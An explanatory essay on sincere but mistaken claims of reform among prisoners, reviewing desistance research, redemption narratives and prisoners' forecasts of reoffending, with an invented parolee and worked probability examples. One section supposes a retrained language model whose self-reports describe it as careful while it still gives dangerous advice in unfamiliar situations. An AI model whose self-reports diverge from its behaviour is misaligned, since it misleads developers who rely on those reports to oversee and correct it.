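# Sincere but fragile reform: when people, or retrained AI models, wrongly report that their values have changed

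## Can someone sincerely claim to have changed and still be wrong?

When people who have done serious wrong claim to have reformed, they are saying that they would no longer do it. Parole boards, probation officers, employers and families have to decide how far to trust such claims, and they usually start by asking whether the speaker is lying. But criminologists who follow people after prison repeatedly find that a speaker can be sincere even though the reform is absent, partial or too weak to last. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem when they retrain a system that behaved badly and then ask it what it now values.

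Owen Rudd, an invented prisoner, is thirty-four and has served five years for a string of robberies. He tells the parole board that he has changed. He has not had a drink since his arrest, he has finished a course on how violent crime affects its victims, and he writes to his daughter every week. He believes what he says, so even a perfect lie detector would find no lie. The board releases him. He works in a warehouse for five months, loses the job, starts drinking again, and robs a shop in the ninth month. He pleads guilty, and a court convicts him before the year is out.

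Rudd was not lying, but that leaves at least three possibilities, and the lie detector gives the same reading for each. Perhaps he had not changed at all, and five years without alcohol, old friends or chances to rob shops had merely felt like a change of character. Perhaps he had come to hate frightening people but still thought about other people's money the way he always had. Or he may have changed a good deal, enough to cope with most years but not with the year he actually had.

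Real parole boards ask for more than honesty. The Parole Board's *Decision Writing Guidance*, which applies in England and Wales, directs members to analyse the prisoner's past offending, the present evidence of change, and how far anyone could manage the risk in future. In California, according to the state corrections department's *The Parole Hearing Process*, the test is whether the prisoner currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger. Signs of remorse are only one factor in that test, and Rudd could show them and still be dangerous.

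### Belief and outcome

A report is sincere when the speaker believes it and does not make it in order to mislead. Rudd badly wanted to get out, but his report could still be sincere, since people often have strong motives for saying things they also believe. Theories of self-deception address whether such a wish can distort the belief itself. Sincerity at the hearing does not determine whether the reform will succeed in the months and years afterwards, so a sincere or insincere report can be followed by either success or failure, which gives four possible combinations.

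| | The change holds | The change does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes he has changed** | True claim | Sincere error |
| **The speaker does not believe it** | Unrecognised change | Lie, if he claims it anyway |

Arguments about whether to trust a prisoner are usually about two of these cells, the true claim and the lie. Rudd belongs under sincere error. The bottom row also includes people who don't claim to have reformed, such as prisoners who say frankly that they expect to keep offending, and are right.

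Some people say they have changed and turn out to be wrong. For *Early attempts at desistance from crime*, Doekhie, Dirkzwager and Nieuwbeerta (2017) interviewed 24 Dutch prisoners shortly before release and again about three months after it. Eleven expected to stay out of crime. Nine of them reported that they had, and two were back in prison. Eight others expected to go on offending, and six did. One of the two who did not, called Pascal in the study, had told the interviewer in prison that he knew no other kind of life and did not want one. Three months after his release, he no longer wanted his old life and talked about getting an education.

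Pascal and Milo look like cases of unrecognised change, though neither is clear-cut. The interviewers asked about future crime, not whether the men had changed. Three months is a short time, and most of the outcomes are self-reported. Both men may well have changed only after making their gloomy forecasts, since Milo credited the support of his girlfriend and family, and Pascal had found a place to live.

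Better evidence comes from delinquent Boston boys whom researchers traced into old age. In *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime*, Sampson and Laub (2005) found that many of the men who stopped offending had committed themselves to doing so without realising it, which they call "desistance by default". The men had put so much into a marriage or a job that they no longer wanted to risk it, and noticed only later. If asked halfway through whether they had reformed, a fair number would presumably have said no, or not understood the question.

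This cell gets little attention because an unrecognised change produces nothing that anybody would investigate, whereas a sincere error like Rudd's produces a victim, a trial and perhaps an inquiry into the board. A board that gives weight to claims of reform will also tend to keep the pessimists in prison, where it cannot find out that it was wrong about them.

### Three claims in one sentence

"I have changed" usually combines a claim about values (I now care about different things), a claim about the self (I am a different sort of person from the one who did that) and a forecast (I will act differently). Rudd made all three at once, and listeners tend to accept or reject them together, but one can easily be true while another is false.

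Suppose Rudd had stayed out of trouble because he was older, sober, slower to anger and afraid of going back. He would have been right about his conduct and about being a different sort of man, but he would still have wanted what he wanted at twenty-five, which was quick money and no boss. If he had told the board that he now cared about the people he robbed, that claim would have been false, and nobody would have found out. Casper, one of the men Doekhie and colleagues interviewed, comes close to this. Before his release, he said he would not refuse a nice opportunity, though he doubted the money would make him happy. Three months later he had turned down several offers. He explained that the police needed only one fingerprint and he would lose his house.

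Someone can be right that his values have changed and that he won't reoffend, but wrong that he has become a different person. A robber may come to care about his daughter, move two hundred miles from his old friends and never rob anyone again. But if he says "I am not that man any more", he is wrong, because he has the same temper and is as impulsive and easily led as ever. He avoids crime by keeping away from whatever brings out those traits.

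When someone sincerely but wrongly claims to have changed, the mistake is probably most often in the prediction about their future behavior, while the rest of the claim is true. People can care about respectable things and still commit crimes, sometimes to pay for those things. Doekhie and Van Ginneken (2019) found in *House, bells and bliss?* that some persistent offenders used criminal means to fill conventional roles. A father who sells drugs to support his children may be telling the truth about how much they matter to him.

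Polaschek and Yesberg's *Desistance in high-risk prisoners* drew on interviews with 288 high-risk men who were about to leave prison in New Zealand. The interviewers asked each man separately how much he wanted to go straight, whether he was planning to, how confident he was, and how far he had changed for the better and for the worse during his sentence. The answers were only partly correlated, which is some evidence that prisoners distinguish between these things. Wanting to go straight scored near the top of a six-point scale, both among men who had completed an intensive treatment programme and among comparison men who had not. Within twelve months of release, 51 percent of the treated men and 65 percent of the comparison men had been convicted of new offences.

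The study does not show how many of those men were sincere. But they had little obvious reason to lie, since the interviewers were university students working independently of the prison service and the men were within weeks of their release dates. Some will have said what sounded decent, but it would be surprising if that explained most of the gap between what these men wanted and what they did.

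### How a sincere claim fails

In the simplest case, the person's values never changed. Prison takes away many of the occasions for offending, so a man can behave well there for years and wrongly conclude that his values have changed. Rudd's sobriety is an example, if alcohol was hard to get where he was.

A change can also be real but narrow or weak. Bart, another of the Dutch prisoners, expected to work hard after his release, but three months later he was back in prison for using force to get money that he said had been his father's. He showed no regret and still thought his forecast of a life without crime was realistic, as long as "no one messes with him". If Bart had changed at all, the change applied only when other people left him alone.

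In other cases, the change is real but circumstances overpower it. The person has new values and intentions that would have lasted with ordinary luck, but in a single month they lose their job and their housing, and an old friend offers them a way back into their former life.

*Fragile reform* is change that is real to some degree but does not hold under ordinary pressure. The term covers narrow and weak changes, but not the man in whom nothing changed. Whether it covers Rudd depends on what counts as ordinary pressure, which is rather harsh for people leaving prison. Losing a warehouse job after five months is not unusual for them. The boundary between a weak change and an overpowered one is therefore partly a judgement about how much a reformed person should be able to withstand.

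A single case can be very hard to classify. Jack, the other hopeful man who returned to prison, broke the rules of his supported housing and lost his place there. That left him without an official address, which breached the conditions of his release. He also became a suspect in a new case. He said he had a job, had committed no crime and had done nothing wrong. He may never have changed, or he may have changed but been sent back because of the housing rules, and the interviews do not show which. The right response depends on the answer. If nothing changed, the prison's programmes did not work on him. If the change was narrow, he needs help with the part it left out. If his circumstances were to blame, housing might have helped him more than another course.

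### When has someone stopped?

All of this assumes that one can tell whether a change has held. Criminologists call the process by which a person who has offended repeatedly stops and does not start again *desistance*. They treat it as a process because, as *Desistance, Rehabilitation and Reintegration* explains, nobody can know the moment at which a behaviour ends for good. *Understanding desistance* (Weaver, 2018) reviews attempts to define it more precisely. One proposal was to use "termination" for the point at which offending ends and "desistance" for the causes that keep it from resuming. In 2004, Shadd Maruna and Stephen Farrall objected that this confuses desistance with its causes. They instead distinguished *primary desistance*, which is any gap in offending, from *secondary desistance*, which is a longer stop accompanied by a new identity as a changed person. One form that identity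 can take is Maruna's "redemption script", a life story in which a good core self overcomes a bad past. Fergus McNeill later added *tertiary desistance*, in which other people also recognise the change.

Rudd's nine months without a robbery count as primary desistance. Before he left prison, he already had the changed identity that belongs to secondary desistance, but he never had the long period without crime that it also requires. Polaschek and Yesberg think that most of the high-risk men they studied had likewise changed their identity by the time they were released. They call this "proto-secondary desistance", and they accept that some or perhaps many of the men would go back to crime. So a person can take on the new identity first and may never go on to stop offending for long.

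No length of time without offending fully proves that someone has changed. *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents* (Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe, 2023) draws on a study that has followed 411 London boys since the early 1960s. Those with a conviction still had a 19 percent chance of another after fifteen crime-free years.

In practice, most studies rely on *reconviction*, a new conviction after release. Official definitions vary, which affects the rates. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice counts an offence if the person commits it within a year of release and is convicted or cautioned for it within that year or the following six months, but it excludes breaches of court orders (*Guide to proven reoffending statistics*, 2026). On this measure, 40.6 percent of adults who left custody between July and September 2024 reoffended, according to the ministry's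 *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026). The rate was 68.2 percent after sentences of under twelve months and 22.9 percent after longer ones. In the New Zealand study, including breaches of parole raised the rate from 51 to 62 percent for the treated men and from 65 to 74 percent for the comparison men.

The larger problem is that many crimes never reach a court. Police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while the national survey of victims estimated 9.6 million, even though it doesn't cover every type of crime. In the London study, of the boys who admitted to burglary, theft or vandalism in their youth, 126 had no conviction by the age of 26 and 120 did. In *Scaling up from convictions to self-reported offending*, Theobald, Farrington and colleagues compared interviews with criminal records for 506 boys in Pittsburgh and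 found that the boys admitted to 22 thefts and acts of violence for every conviction. Martin, one of the Dutch ex-prisoners, had kept every condition of his parole when the interviewer met him again, but he was robbing other drug dealers, who could not easily go to the police.

Reconviction can also make someone who has changed look unchanged. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, notes that some convictions are wrongful and that a yes-or-no measure cannot show that someone is offending less often or less seriously than before. A man who once robbed shops every week and now has a single conviction for shoplifting counts as a failure. Reconviction figures would therefore put both him and Martin in the wrong column of the table, with Martin as reformed and the shoplifter as unchanged.

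### Retrained language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted, using enormous quantities of text, until it is good at predicting what comes next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on chosen examples, which adjusts the numbers again to make similar answers more likely. Suppose that a model has been giving dangerous advice and its developer fine-tunes it on good advice. The developer needs to know how far the change reaches, but this is hard to find out because nobody can yet reliably read a model's values from its numbers, and tests cover only a small share of the situations that users will put it in. The developer can easily ask the model what it cares about and get fluent answers, but fine-tuning can change those answers too, and not necessarily in step with the advice. A retrained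 model's answers might describe it as careful while it still gives dangerous advice in situations unlike the training examples, even if nothing in it aims to deceive. People disagree about whether a model believes its reports about itself in the sense in which Rudd believed what he told the board.

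## Do people who relapse tell the same story of change as people who do not?

A parole board can learn from the way a prisoner explains his reform only if people who return to crime tend to explain themselves differently from people who don't. In the mid-1990s, the criminologist Shadd Maruna compared the two groups' accounts in Liverpool and found a large difference. Researchers in Massachusetts later interviewed people who had served life sentences. Nearly all of them, including those who were back in prison, told the story Maruna had heard from people who had stopped offending. Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers chose to interview.

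### The Liverpool study

Maruna began alone and mostly at his own expense. *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice* (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004) describes how he spent his days at probation offices and resettlement projects, lived for a month in a men's hostel, and asked each former prisoner he met to introduce him to others. Colleagues joined him when larger grants came in, and the team interviewed just over 100 people. Most had been to prison for drug or property crimes, and none for murder, manslaughter or sexual assault.

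The interviewers asked people to tell their life stories as if they were writing an autobiography, a method adapted from the psychologist Dan McAdams. The team then compared two groups. About 55 people counted as desisting, because they had once offended habitually but said that they had avoided crime for at least a year and intended to keep avoiding it. Another 34 counted as active, because they admitted to current crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. The two groups had similar histories. A typical member of either was about thirty, had left school at sixteen without qualifications, had first gone to prison at twenty, and had served around three years in all.

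The researchers gave selected parts of the interviews to two graduate students who had no identifying information about the speakers. Using established coding guides, the students scored excuses, justifications, and themes such as *agency*, a person's sense of directing his own life, and *generativity*, the wish to create or pass on something of lasting value, especially to the next generation. This made the results less dependent on the researchers' own reading of the interviews, but the safeguard was probably imperfect, since a reader can often tell from a life story whether the speaker is still committing crimes.

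*Making Good*, Maruna's 2001 book about the study, calls the active offenders' story the *condemnation script*. These offenders felt doomed to go on as they were. A 33-year-old heroin dealer said he was resigned to being an addict until he died. A 28-year-old man said he would never get a decent job, so it looked as if he would go back to crime. The question that best separated the two groups was what they saw in their lives five or ten years ahead, and many of the active offenders could hardly answer it. One car thief said that maybe he would win the lottery, and a surprising number of others listed a lottery win among their personal goals. Maruna and colleagues thought much of this outlook was quite level-headed, given the poverty, stigma and criminal friends they described.

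The desisting group told the *redemption script*. They admitted their crimes but said that the person who committed them "wasn't the real me". One 30-year-old man said that he had always been intelligent, honest and loving inside, and that his whole criminal life had been an act. They also found a use for the bad years, usually by warning younger people. One 33-year-old man told his brother's children that he and their father had wasted fifteen or sixteen years. The group also described going straight as an act of rebellion. They had always thought of themselves as defiant, and they believed that "the System" wanted to keep them cycling between crime and prison, so they could stop offending without seeing themselves as tamed.

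Some of this is doubtful, since few people who committed burglaries for ten years were honest and hard-working all along. Maruna himself suspected that parts of the script were illusions, though perhaps useful ones. He still concluded that ex-offenders *need* a coherent, law-abiding identity to stop offending, including an account of why they committed crimes and why they are no longer like that. The groups still explained bad events in their lives differently after the researchers controlled for age, marriage, employment, drug use and earlier convictions.

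### Who was missing from Liverpool

Maruna and colleagues say that most of the ex-prisoners they met were neither clearly going straight nor committed to crime. The researchers concentrated on the two extremes to understand where reform starts and where it ends. That was a reasonable choice, but it left out the people who matter most to a parole board.

Owen Rudd, the invented robber, would never have qualified for either group. While he was working at the warehouse, he had not gone straight for long enough. After the robbery, he would not have fit among the active offenders because he was in prison, while they were living in and around Liverpool, and because he would probably have said that he still wanted to stop.

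The Liverpool team compared people who said they had stopped offending with people who said they had not, so it would have been strange if both groups had told a story of reform. The result is still informative, because the selection did not require the desisting group to talk about a true self or about saving young people, and the active offenders might have been cheerful about their crimes instead of resigned to them. But the comparison cannot show whether the redemption script distinguishes people whose reform will last from those whose reform will not.

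Another problem is that the interviewers met everyone after the outcome, or at least after the part of it that they used to sort people. A man who has stayed out of crime for a year has had that year to work out why, and his confident explanation may be a result of his success. An active offender may have been hopeful until his last conviction. To find out whether the story or the outcome came first, researchers have to question people before release and then see who reoffends, as others have done with prisoners' forecasts of their own reoffending.

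The researchers also counted people as desisters after only a year without crime, and they took people's word for it. Some of the 55 presumably went back to crime later. If so, the study counted relapsers who had told the redemption script as evidence that desisters tell it.

### People released from life sentences

In *The role of transformation narratives in desistance among released lifers*, Liem and Richardson (2014) interviewed 67 people who had served a life sentence, some of them out on parole and others back in prison. They looked for a "transformation narrative", in which a new, law-abiding self has replaced an old, criminal one. Its three main elements also appear in the Liverpool study: a core self that was good all along, a wish to give something back, and a sense of agency.

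Almost everyone, including those who had persisted in crime, described a good core self and a wish to give back. But people on parole tended to describe themselves as in charge of their lives, while people back in prison did not. Liem and Richardson therefore advised that programmes for prisoners and ex-prisoners work on restoring this sense of agency instead of teaching people to present a story about their good core and generous motives.

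*Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers* (Liem and Garcin, 2014) describes the same project in more detail. The sample was 64 men from the Boston area who had been convicted of homicide and had spent an average of about 21 years in prison. Twenty-eight were living outside and 36 were back in prison. The researchers found the men outside through lawyers and organisations that help ex-offenders, and the Massachusetts Department of Correction identified the men inside. The interviews lasted one to six hours.

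Both groups of men talked about their old selves in the past tense. They did not consider themselves violent people and attributed their violence to group pressure or to growing up around crime and drugs. Almost all of them insisted that they had changed by the time they faced the parole board. One man had stayed out for almost fourteen years before he returned to prison. If he was as law-abiding as he appeared, an interviewer using the Liverpool criteria would have classed him as desisting in nearly all of those years.

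The parole board may partly explain why so many of these men told the same story. Except for four whose convictions the courts had overturned and two who had served their full terms, they could get out only by satisfying a board. Men with no story of change were presumably more likely to stay in prison, and so to be missing from Liem and Garcin's interviews. In that case, the story could look useless for predicting relapse among released men even if it had helped the board choose between applicants. The interviews cannot show whether this happened, because they included no one the board had turned down.

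Prison courses probably mattered as well. Most of the men first signed up to improve their chances of parole, and the courses taught them to talk about discarding an old criminal self and discovering a real one. This did not necessarily make the story insincere. One man, out on parole, said he had joined programmes only to get released and had not believed in them until he looked at some of the material and recognised himself in it. Asking only whether he was sincere would have produced different answers early and late in the course, though he may not have changed in any other way.

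### How much can a listener learn from the story?

Suppose 100 people leave prison and 40 of them will stop offending. Of those 40, 38 tell the redemption story, as do 54 of the other 60. These numbers are invented, but they follow the Massachusetts pattern, in which nearly everyone tells the story.

Altogether, 92 people tell the story, and 38 of them (41 percent) will desist. For a listener who knows nothing else about a person, hearing a complete and moving account of how that person changed should raise the estimated chance that the person will desist only from 40 percent to 41 percent.

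The story adds so little because its value as evidence depends on how much *more* often desisters tell it than relapsers do. The rates are 95 percent and 90 percent, and the first divided by the second, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*, is about 1.06. Multiplying the original odds of 40 to 60 by that ratio gives roughly 42 to 60, which is the same 41 percent. Knowing only that 95 percent of desisters tell the story does not help a listener decide whether to believe it. If only 12 of the 60 relapsers had told the story, 38 of the 50 people telling it would have been desisters, and hearing it would have raised the chance from 40 to 76 percent.

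A listener learns more from the rare person who does not tell the story. In the example, two of the eight such people will desist, so the chance of desisting falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. But a board would seldom meet such a person and might easily misjudge him. Pascal, the Dutch prisoner who wrongly expected to go on offending, would have been one of the two who desist.

All 54 of the relapsers could be sincere, and their accounts would still be nearly useless for telling them apart from the 38.

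### Does a sense of control do better?

The difference in agency looks more promising. Liem and Garcin describe a man who got his learner's permit within four hours of leaving prison and his full driving licence five days later. He said he had told everyone before his release that he would own a home within two or three years, and he had approval to buy one exactly two years after he got out. Men who were back in prison more often explained what had happened to them by pointing to the economy, a bad crowd or having no one to rely on.

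Eight of the men outside lacked a strong sense of control, and ten of the men in prison had one. Liem and Garcin give the size of the prison group as 36 in most places and 38 in one. If the number is 36, about 71 percent of the men outside and 28 percent of the men inside talked as if they ran their own lives. At those rates, about 29 of the 40 desisters and 17 of the 60 others in the imaginary hundred would talk that way. Hearing this from someone would then raise the chance of desistance from 40 percent to 63 percent, which is much better than 41.

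That figure is probably too high, mainly because Liem and Garcin interviewed these men after the outcome was known. Prison takes away a man's control over when he eats, whom he sees and when he leaves. The men inside often said their fate was in the hands of their parole officer, which is close to legally true for someone on lifetime parole. People also tend to take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. In his third month at the warehouse, Rudd might have said that he got the job through his own efforts, but back in a cell he would be more likely to talk about losing it.

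Liem and Garcin raise this objection themselves, noting that the men in prison may have played down their own control and the men outside may have played it up. They also consider whether the men outside simply had more support, and reply that both groups had much the same troubles with partners, children and work. That fairly answers the point about support, but it does not show how the men in prison would have talked before they went back.

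Nobody knows how many of the 26 men in prison who sounded powerless had lost their sense of control only after returning there. If half had, then 23 of the 36 men in prison would have sounded in control beforehand, and hearing a man sound in control would have raised his estimated chance of desistance to only 43 percent.

Work may explain some of the difference too. Thirteen of the 28 men outside had jobs in counselling, compared with three of the 36 inside. Men who counsel other ex-prisoners get a lot of practice talking about taking charge of one's life, and organisations that help ex-offenders are a likely place to find them. But the sense of control may have come first, if men with more drive were the ones who got such jobs.

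The outcome measure was rough. One man in the successful group admitted that he had sold drugs ever since his release two years earlier. One of the men inside had a strong sense of control, and had gone back to prison because his parole officer visited his house while he was at his brother's without having given notice. Seven of the men outside had returned to prison at some point after their release. Mistakes of this kind would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so they are not a reason to think the difference in agency was due to chance.

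The best support for the agency finding comes from Liverpool, where active offenders described themselves as pawns of forces outside their control even though they were not in prison when interviewed. Imprisonment at the time of the interview therefore cannot fully explain the finding. But these offenders had no plans to stop, and neither study measured agency in people who were trying to reform and then followed them to see who succeeded. A board would be justified in paying more attention to a prisoner's sense of control than to his account of his true self, but it has no good estimate of how much more.

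### When institutions ask for the story

If telling a story of redemption brings rewards, more of the people who will relapse can be expected to tell one. Schreeche-Powell (2026), in *Making Good to Making Space*, argues that such stories are now rewarded. Universities, charities and government bodies increasingly invite former prisoners to advise them, speak at events and help with research, and redemption has become what Schreeche-Powell calls an "institutional entry requirement" for this work. People who can give a coherent, hopeful account of their transformation get the platforms and the jobs, while people who are angry about prison, or unsure whether they have changed, find it harder to be heard.

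Schreeche-Powell is criticizing the institutions, not Maruna's book. Schreeche-Powell points out that Maruna had already warned in 2001 that society makes some stories easy to tell and pushes others aside, and had called the desisters' very positive accounts a form of "willful cognitive distortion". In Schreeche-Powell's view, institutions adopted the script without these warnings.

This is an argument with no count of who gets invited and who does not, and it concerns advisory work more than parole. But the same pressure exists at a parole hearing, where the reward is release. In the worked example, all but two of the desisters already tell the story, so if this pressure leads more people to tell it, any new tellers beyond those two must be relapsers. As the number of relapsers who tell it rises from 54 towards 60, the one percentage point that a listener gained from the story disappears.

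But the story was common long before 2001. Schreeche-Powell acknowledges that religious bodies and prisons had demanded accounts of reform for generations. In *Interview of Prof. Shadd Maruna* (Cheliotis and Giannoulis, 2025), Maruna says that people take most of their stories from religion, folk tales, and the films and books they grew up with. People who will relapse grew up with the same films and books as people who will not, so they probably draw on the same plots.

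Maruna also complained in the interview about programmes that cite his work and simply tell people to change their narrative. He thinks a narrative changes when someone has new experiences that don't fit the old one, such as leading a group or helping others. On that view, a prisoner taught the script in a classroom has learned it without the experiences that would normally produce it. A listener would do better to ask about the experiences, which other people can often confirm.

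Maruna (2025), in *Redeeming Desistance*, his presidential address to the American Society of Criminology, accepts that desistance research can be accused of treating reform as too individual a matter and of taking over the voices of the people it studied. In a talk that May, *Desistance is dead, long live desistance?*, he suggested that the field may no longer be relevant in the current political climate. But he tried to structure the address itself as a redemption script, and he expects such scripts to be useful again in a social movement led by people who have been through the criminal justice system, because the scripts inspire hope and move people to act.

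That defence can hold even if the script predicts nothing. A former robber's story can encourage a prisoner to enrol on a course, or an employer to take a chance on someone, whether or not the robber stays out of trouble. Maruna strongly supports giving former offenders public roles, but he told Cheliotis and Giannoulis that some who were made spokespeople have relapsed, and he partly blamed the strain of living up to the position.

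## How well do prisoners predict their own reoffending?

Prisoners as a group expect far too little reoffending, but those who expect less of it tend to reoffend less. Unlike the life stories from Liverpool and Massachusetts, prisoners' forecasts come before the outcome, so researchers can check them against later records. In Sheffield, nearly all of a group of young offenders wanted to stop, but four in five had a new conviction within about three years. In Finland, prisoners who expected to commit the most crime were four times as likely to return to it quickly as those who expected to commit none.

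### Two ways for a forecast to be right

Suppose Owen Rudd, the invented robber, had told the parole board that he had a 10 percent chance of robbing anyone again. His later robbery wouldn't prove that number wrong, because about one in ten people with a 10 percent chance will rob again. Testing such forecasts requires a group. If 100 prisoners each put their chance of reoffending at 10 percent and about ten reoffend, their forecasts are well *calibrated*, meaning that the predicted rate matches the actual rate. If 50 reoffend, the forecasts are badly calibrated.

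*Discrimination* measures whether people who predict a better outcome do better. Suppose half of the 100 prisoners put their chance of reoffending at 5 percent and the other half at 15 percent, and that 20 of the first fifty and 30 of the second fifty reoffend. Both halves were far too hopeful, but you could still have used their forecasts to pick out the safer half, which reoffended at a rate of 40 percent rather than 60. If all 100 had said 50 percent, their calibration would have been perfect, but their answers would have been useless for telling one prisoner from another.

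A parole board can correct for bad calibration. If it knows from experience that prisoners who put their risk of reoffending at 5 percent actually reoffend at a rate of 40 percent, it can treat an answer of 5 percent as 40 percent. But if all prisoners give the same answer, no correction can show which of them are more likely to reoffend.

### Hopes and outcomes

Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2006), in *Prisoners' Positive Illusions of Their Post-Release Success*, asked prisoners in the United States and the United Kingdom to forecast their own reoffending. Both groups were too optimistic compared with official reoffending rates. This comparison is a little imprecise, because an unusually low-risk group would have been right to predict less reoffending than the official rate. But the British prisoners also thought they were less likely to reoffend than the average prisoner, which cannot be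 true of everyone in a typical group. Their forecasts also reflected few of the factors known to be associated with reoffending.

Other surveys have found similar confidence. In *When in doubt*, Haverkate and Wright (2021) asked 200 women in Arizona prisons to rate, from 0 to 100 percent, how prepared they were to stay out of prison after release, and 72 percent answered 100. Haverkate and Wright also cite a Norwegian survey in which 80 percent of 260 prisoners rated their chances of staying out as good or rather good. By comparison, they estimate that 330,000 of the roughly 600,000 people who leave American prisons each year will be back within five years. However, women return less often than men, and a woman could feel as prepared as possible while knowing that her odds of staying out are poor.

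Some groups are less confident. In a survey of imprisoned drug dealers, *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence*, only 27 percent were completely certain that they would even try to give up crime.

The Sheffield study, described in *Can Persistent Offenders Acquire Virtue?* (Bottoms and Shapland, 2014), followed 113 young men. At the first interview, they were nearly 21 on average and had already been through the courts about eight times for offences such as burglary, theft and violence. Most of the first interviews took place in a prison or a young offenders' institution. The researchers tried to interview each man four times over roughly three years, and completed the last interview with 78 percent of them.

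Doekhie and colleagues report that 56 percent of these men said at the first interview that they had decided to give up crime in the near future. Another 37 percent wanted to give it up but did not know whether they could. Three years later, 90 of the 113 had a new conviction.

The 37 percent who were unsure had not really made a forecast, so the miscalibration must be among the men who had decided to stop offending. Nobody reports their results separately, but there were about 63 of them, and only 23 men in the whole sample avoided a conviction. Even if all 23 had decided to stop, the other 40 men in that group, or 63 percent of it, were convicted. The official risk scale used in England and Wales came much closer to the actual result, giving the sample an average 77 percent chance of reconviction within two years.

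The Oxford study had a longer follow-up. In *So Prison Works, Does It?*, Burnett and Maruna (2004) examined the full criminal histories of 130 men about ten years after their release and judged that only 23 were desisting. The others had averaged six more convictions and 27 more months in prison. According to Doekhie and colleagues, most of the men in this study had wanted or intended to give up crime, as had most of the prisoners in the four other follow-up studies they found. Even if "most" meant only 66 of the 130, at least 43 men who had wanted or intended to give up crime were not desisting.

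Ten years is a demanding test, however, and prisoners who say they are going straight seldom say for how long. The follow-ups in those five studies ranged from three months to ten years. A prisoner who reoffends once counts as a failure from then on, so the same hopeful forecasts look less accurate the longer researchers wait, and Rudd's forecast, for example, would have looked accurate for the first eight months.

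### What a yes-or-no outcome hides

The Sheffield men did much better than the 80 percent figure suggests. Just before the first interview, they averaged 8.2 recorded offences per man per year at liberty. In the period after the third interview, they averaged 2.6, a drop of about two-thirds. The men's own reports of their offending showed a similar drop, although some men kept offending at the same rate or got worse.

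An improvement of this size hardly shows up when the only question is whether someone has a new conviction. Imagine a man whose recorded offences come at random, at a steady rate of 2.6 a year. He has about a 7 percent chance of getting through one year without an offence, and far less than a 1 percent chance of getting through three. He could have cut his offending by two-thirds and still be almost certain to count as a failure. (Real offenders differ a good deal from one another, which helps to explain how a fifth of the Sheffield men avoided conviction altogether.)

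If a man decides to stop offending and predicts that he will, but goes from eight offences a year to two, his prediction is wrong. If he also said that he was changing, he was at least partly right about that.

His decision may not have caused the drop, though. The 8.2 figure covers the time just before the first interview, and since most of the men were in custody by then, they had probably been offending at close to their highest rate. Offending also falls especially fast in the early twenties, which is why Bottoms and Shapland chose men of that age. They found that men with longer criminal histories were less likely to stop, and that current social circumstances also mattered. Some of the drop would presumably have happened even if none of the men had decided to stop.

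### Do the more hopeful prisoners do better?

Nearly all the high-risk New Zealand men whom Polaschek and Yesberg studied wanted to stop offending, but most had a new conviction within a year. Because almost all the men wanted to stop, knowing that a man wanted to does not help much in predicting whether he would be reconvicted.

Asking about plans worked better. The interviewers asked each man whether he planned to go straight or thought he might still get involved in some crime, and he chose one of six answers, from "definitely still involved in crime" to "definitely going straight". This was the only rating that predicted every type of reconviction the researchers studied. Most of the men expected life outside to be "really good", but those with this general optimism were no less likely to reoffend than the others.

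Polaschek and Yesberg report the strength of the link as an *odds ratio* of 0.76 per point on the scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a man with a 60 percent risk has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A man who answers one point more hopefully, but thinks he has changed just as much in prison, has odds of 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14. That is a probability of 1.14 / 2.14, or about 53 percent.

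One point on the scale therefore goes with a fall in the risk of reconviction from 60 percent to 53. Polaschek and Yesberg describe this as a 24 percent decrease in the likelihood of reconviction, but the 24 percent applies to the odds. A 24 percent decrease in the risk itself would bring it down to 46 percent, a fall about twice as large. A three-point difference would go with a fall from 60 percent to 40, but gaps that wide were probably uncommon because most men answered near the hopeful end.

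The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.99, so one point could lower a 60 percent risk to 47 percent or barely lower it at all. The calculation didn't account for whether a man had completed the intensive treatment programme. Treated men were more committed to going straight and less likely to have a new conviction, so the rating may have predicted reconviction partly because it reflected who had been treated, which a parole board can already see in the file.

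The Finnish study found a wider spread. In *The Robustness of Self-Control as a Predictor of Recidivism*, Kivivuori, Linderborg and colleagues (2012) surveyed 351 men serving sentences of eight months or less. They asked whether, after release, the men would ever shoplift, use cannabis, drive over the alcohol limit, hit someone in anger or commit a burglary. They counted how many of the five each man thought at least possible, then checked the prison register for two years.

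Within two years, 49 percent of the men had committed an offence that brought a new prison sentence or community service. The quickest quarter had done so within 135 days. Of the men who predicted none of the five offences, 14 percent were in that quickest quarter, compared with 56 percent of those who predicted all five. The odds of being in it were almost eight times higher for the men who predicted all five, but these two groups are the ends of the scale, and most men were presumably somewhere between them.

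Kivivuori and colleagues warn against using such answers to predict what individuals will do, because 44 percent of the men who foresaw all five offences were not in the quickest quarter. They call these cases false positives, which seems a little unfair, because the men had said what they might *ever* do, not what they would do in the next 135 days. Someone who expected to smoke cannabis and drive home after a few beers could do both for years without it appearing in the register.

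The factors linked to the men's forecasts did not always predict their records. Men who had been through divorces, evictions and lost jobs expected to commit more crime, but those events did not predict who reoffended. Parole boards like to hear remorse, and men who felt it expected to commit less crime. The men with the most remorse also had about half the odds of being in the quarter who reoffended soonest, but that difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. A larger sample might have confirmed it. The men's descriptions of their own character predicted reoffending better. Those who described themselves as low in self-control, for example by agreeing that they liked to take risks, had about four times the odds of being among the soonest to reoffend as those who rated themselves high.

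Of the 19 Dutch prisoners who gave Doekhie and colleagues a clear forecast, 15 turned out to be right. The group is small, but a match that good would happen by chance only around one time in fifty. Calibration also looks perfect, since eleven men expected to avoid crime and the same number said they had.

But that was after three months, when almost all of them were still under supervision, and the evidence was mostly their own reports. The five men who had been unsure did about as well as the confident ones: four reported no crime. Close supervision may explain some of the apparent effect of confidence. A larger Dutch analysis, *Desistance of Prisoners*, used both official records and self-reports for 1,904 prisoners over two years, and also found a clear association between what they expected and what they did.

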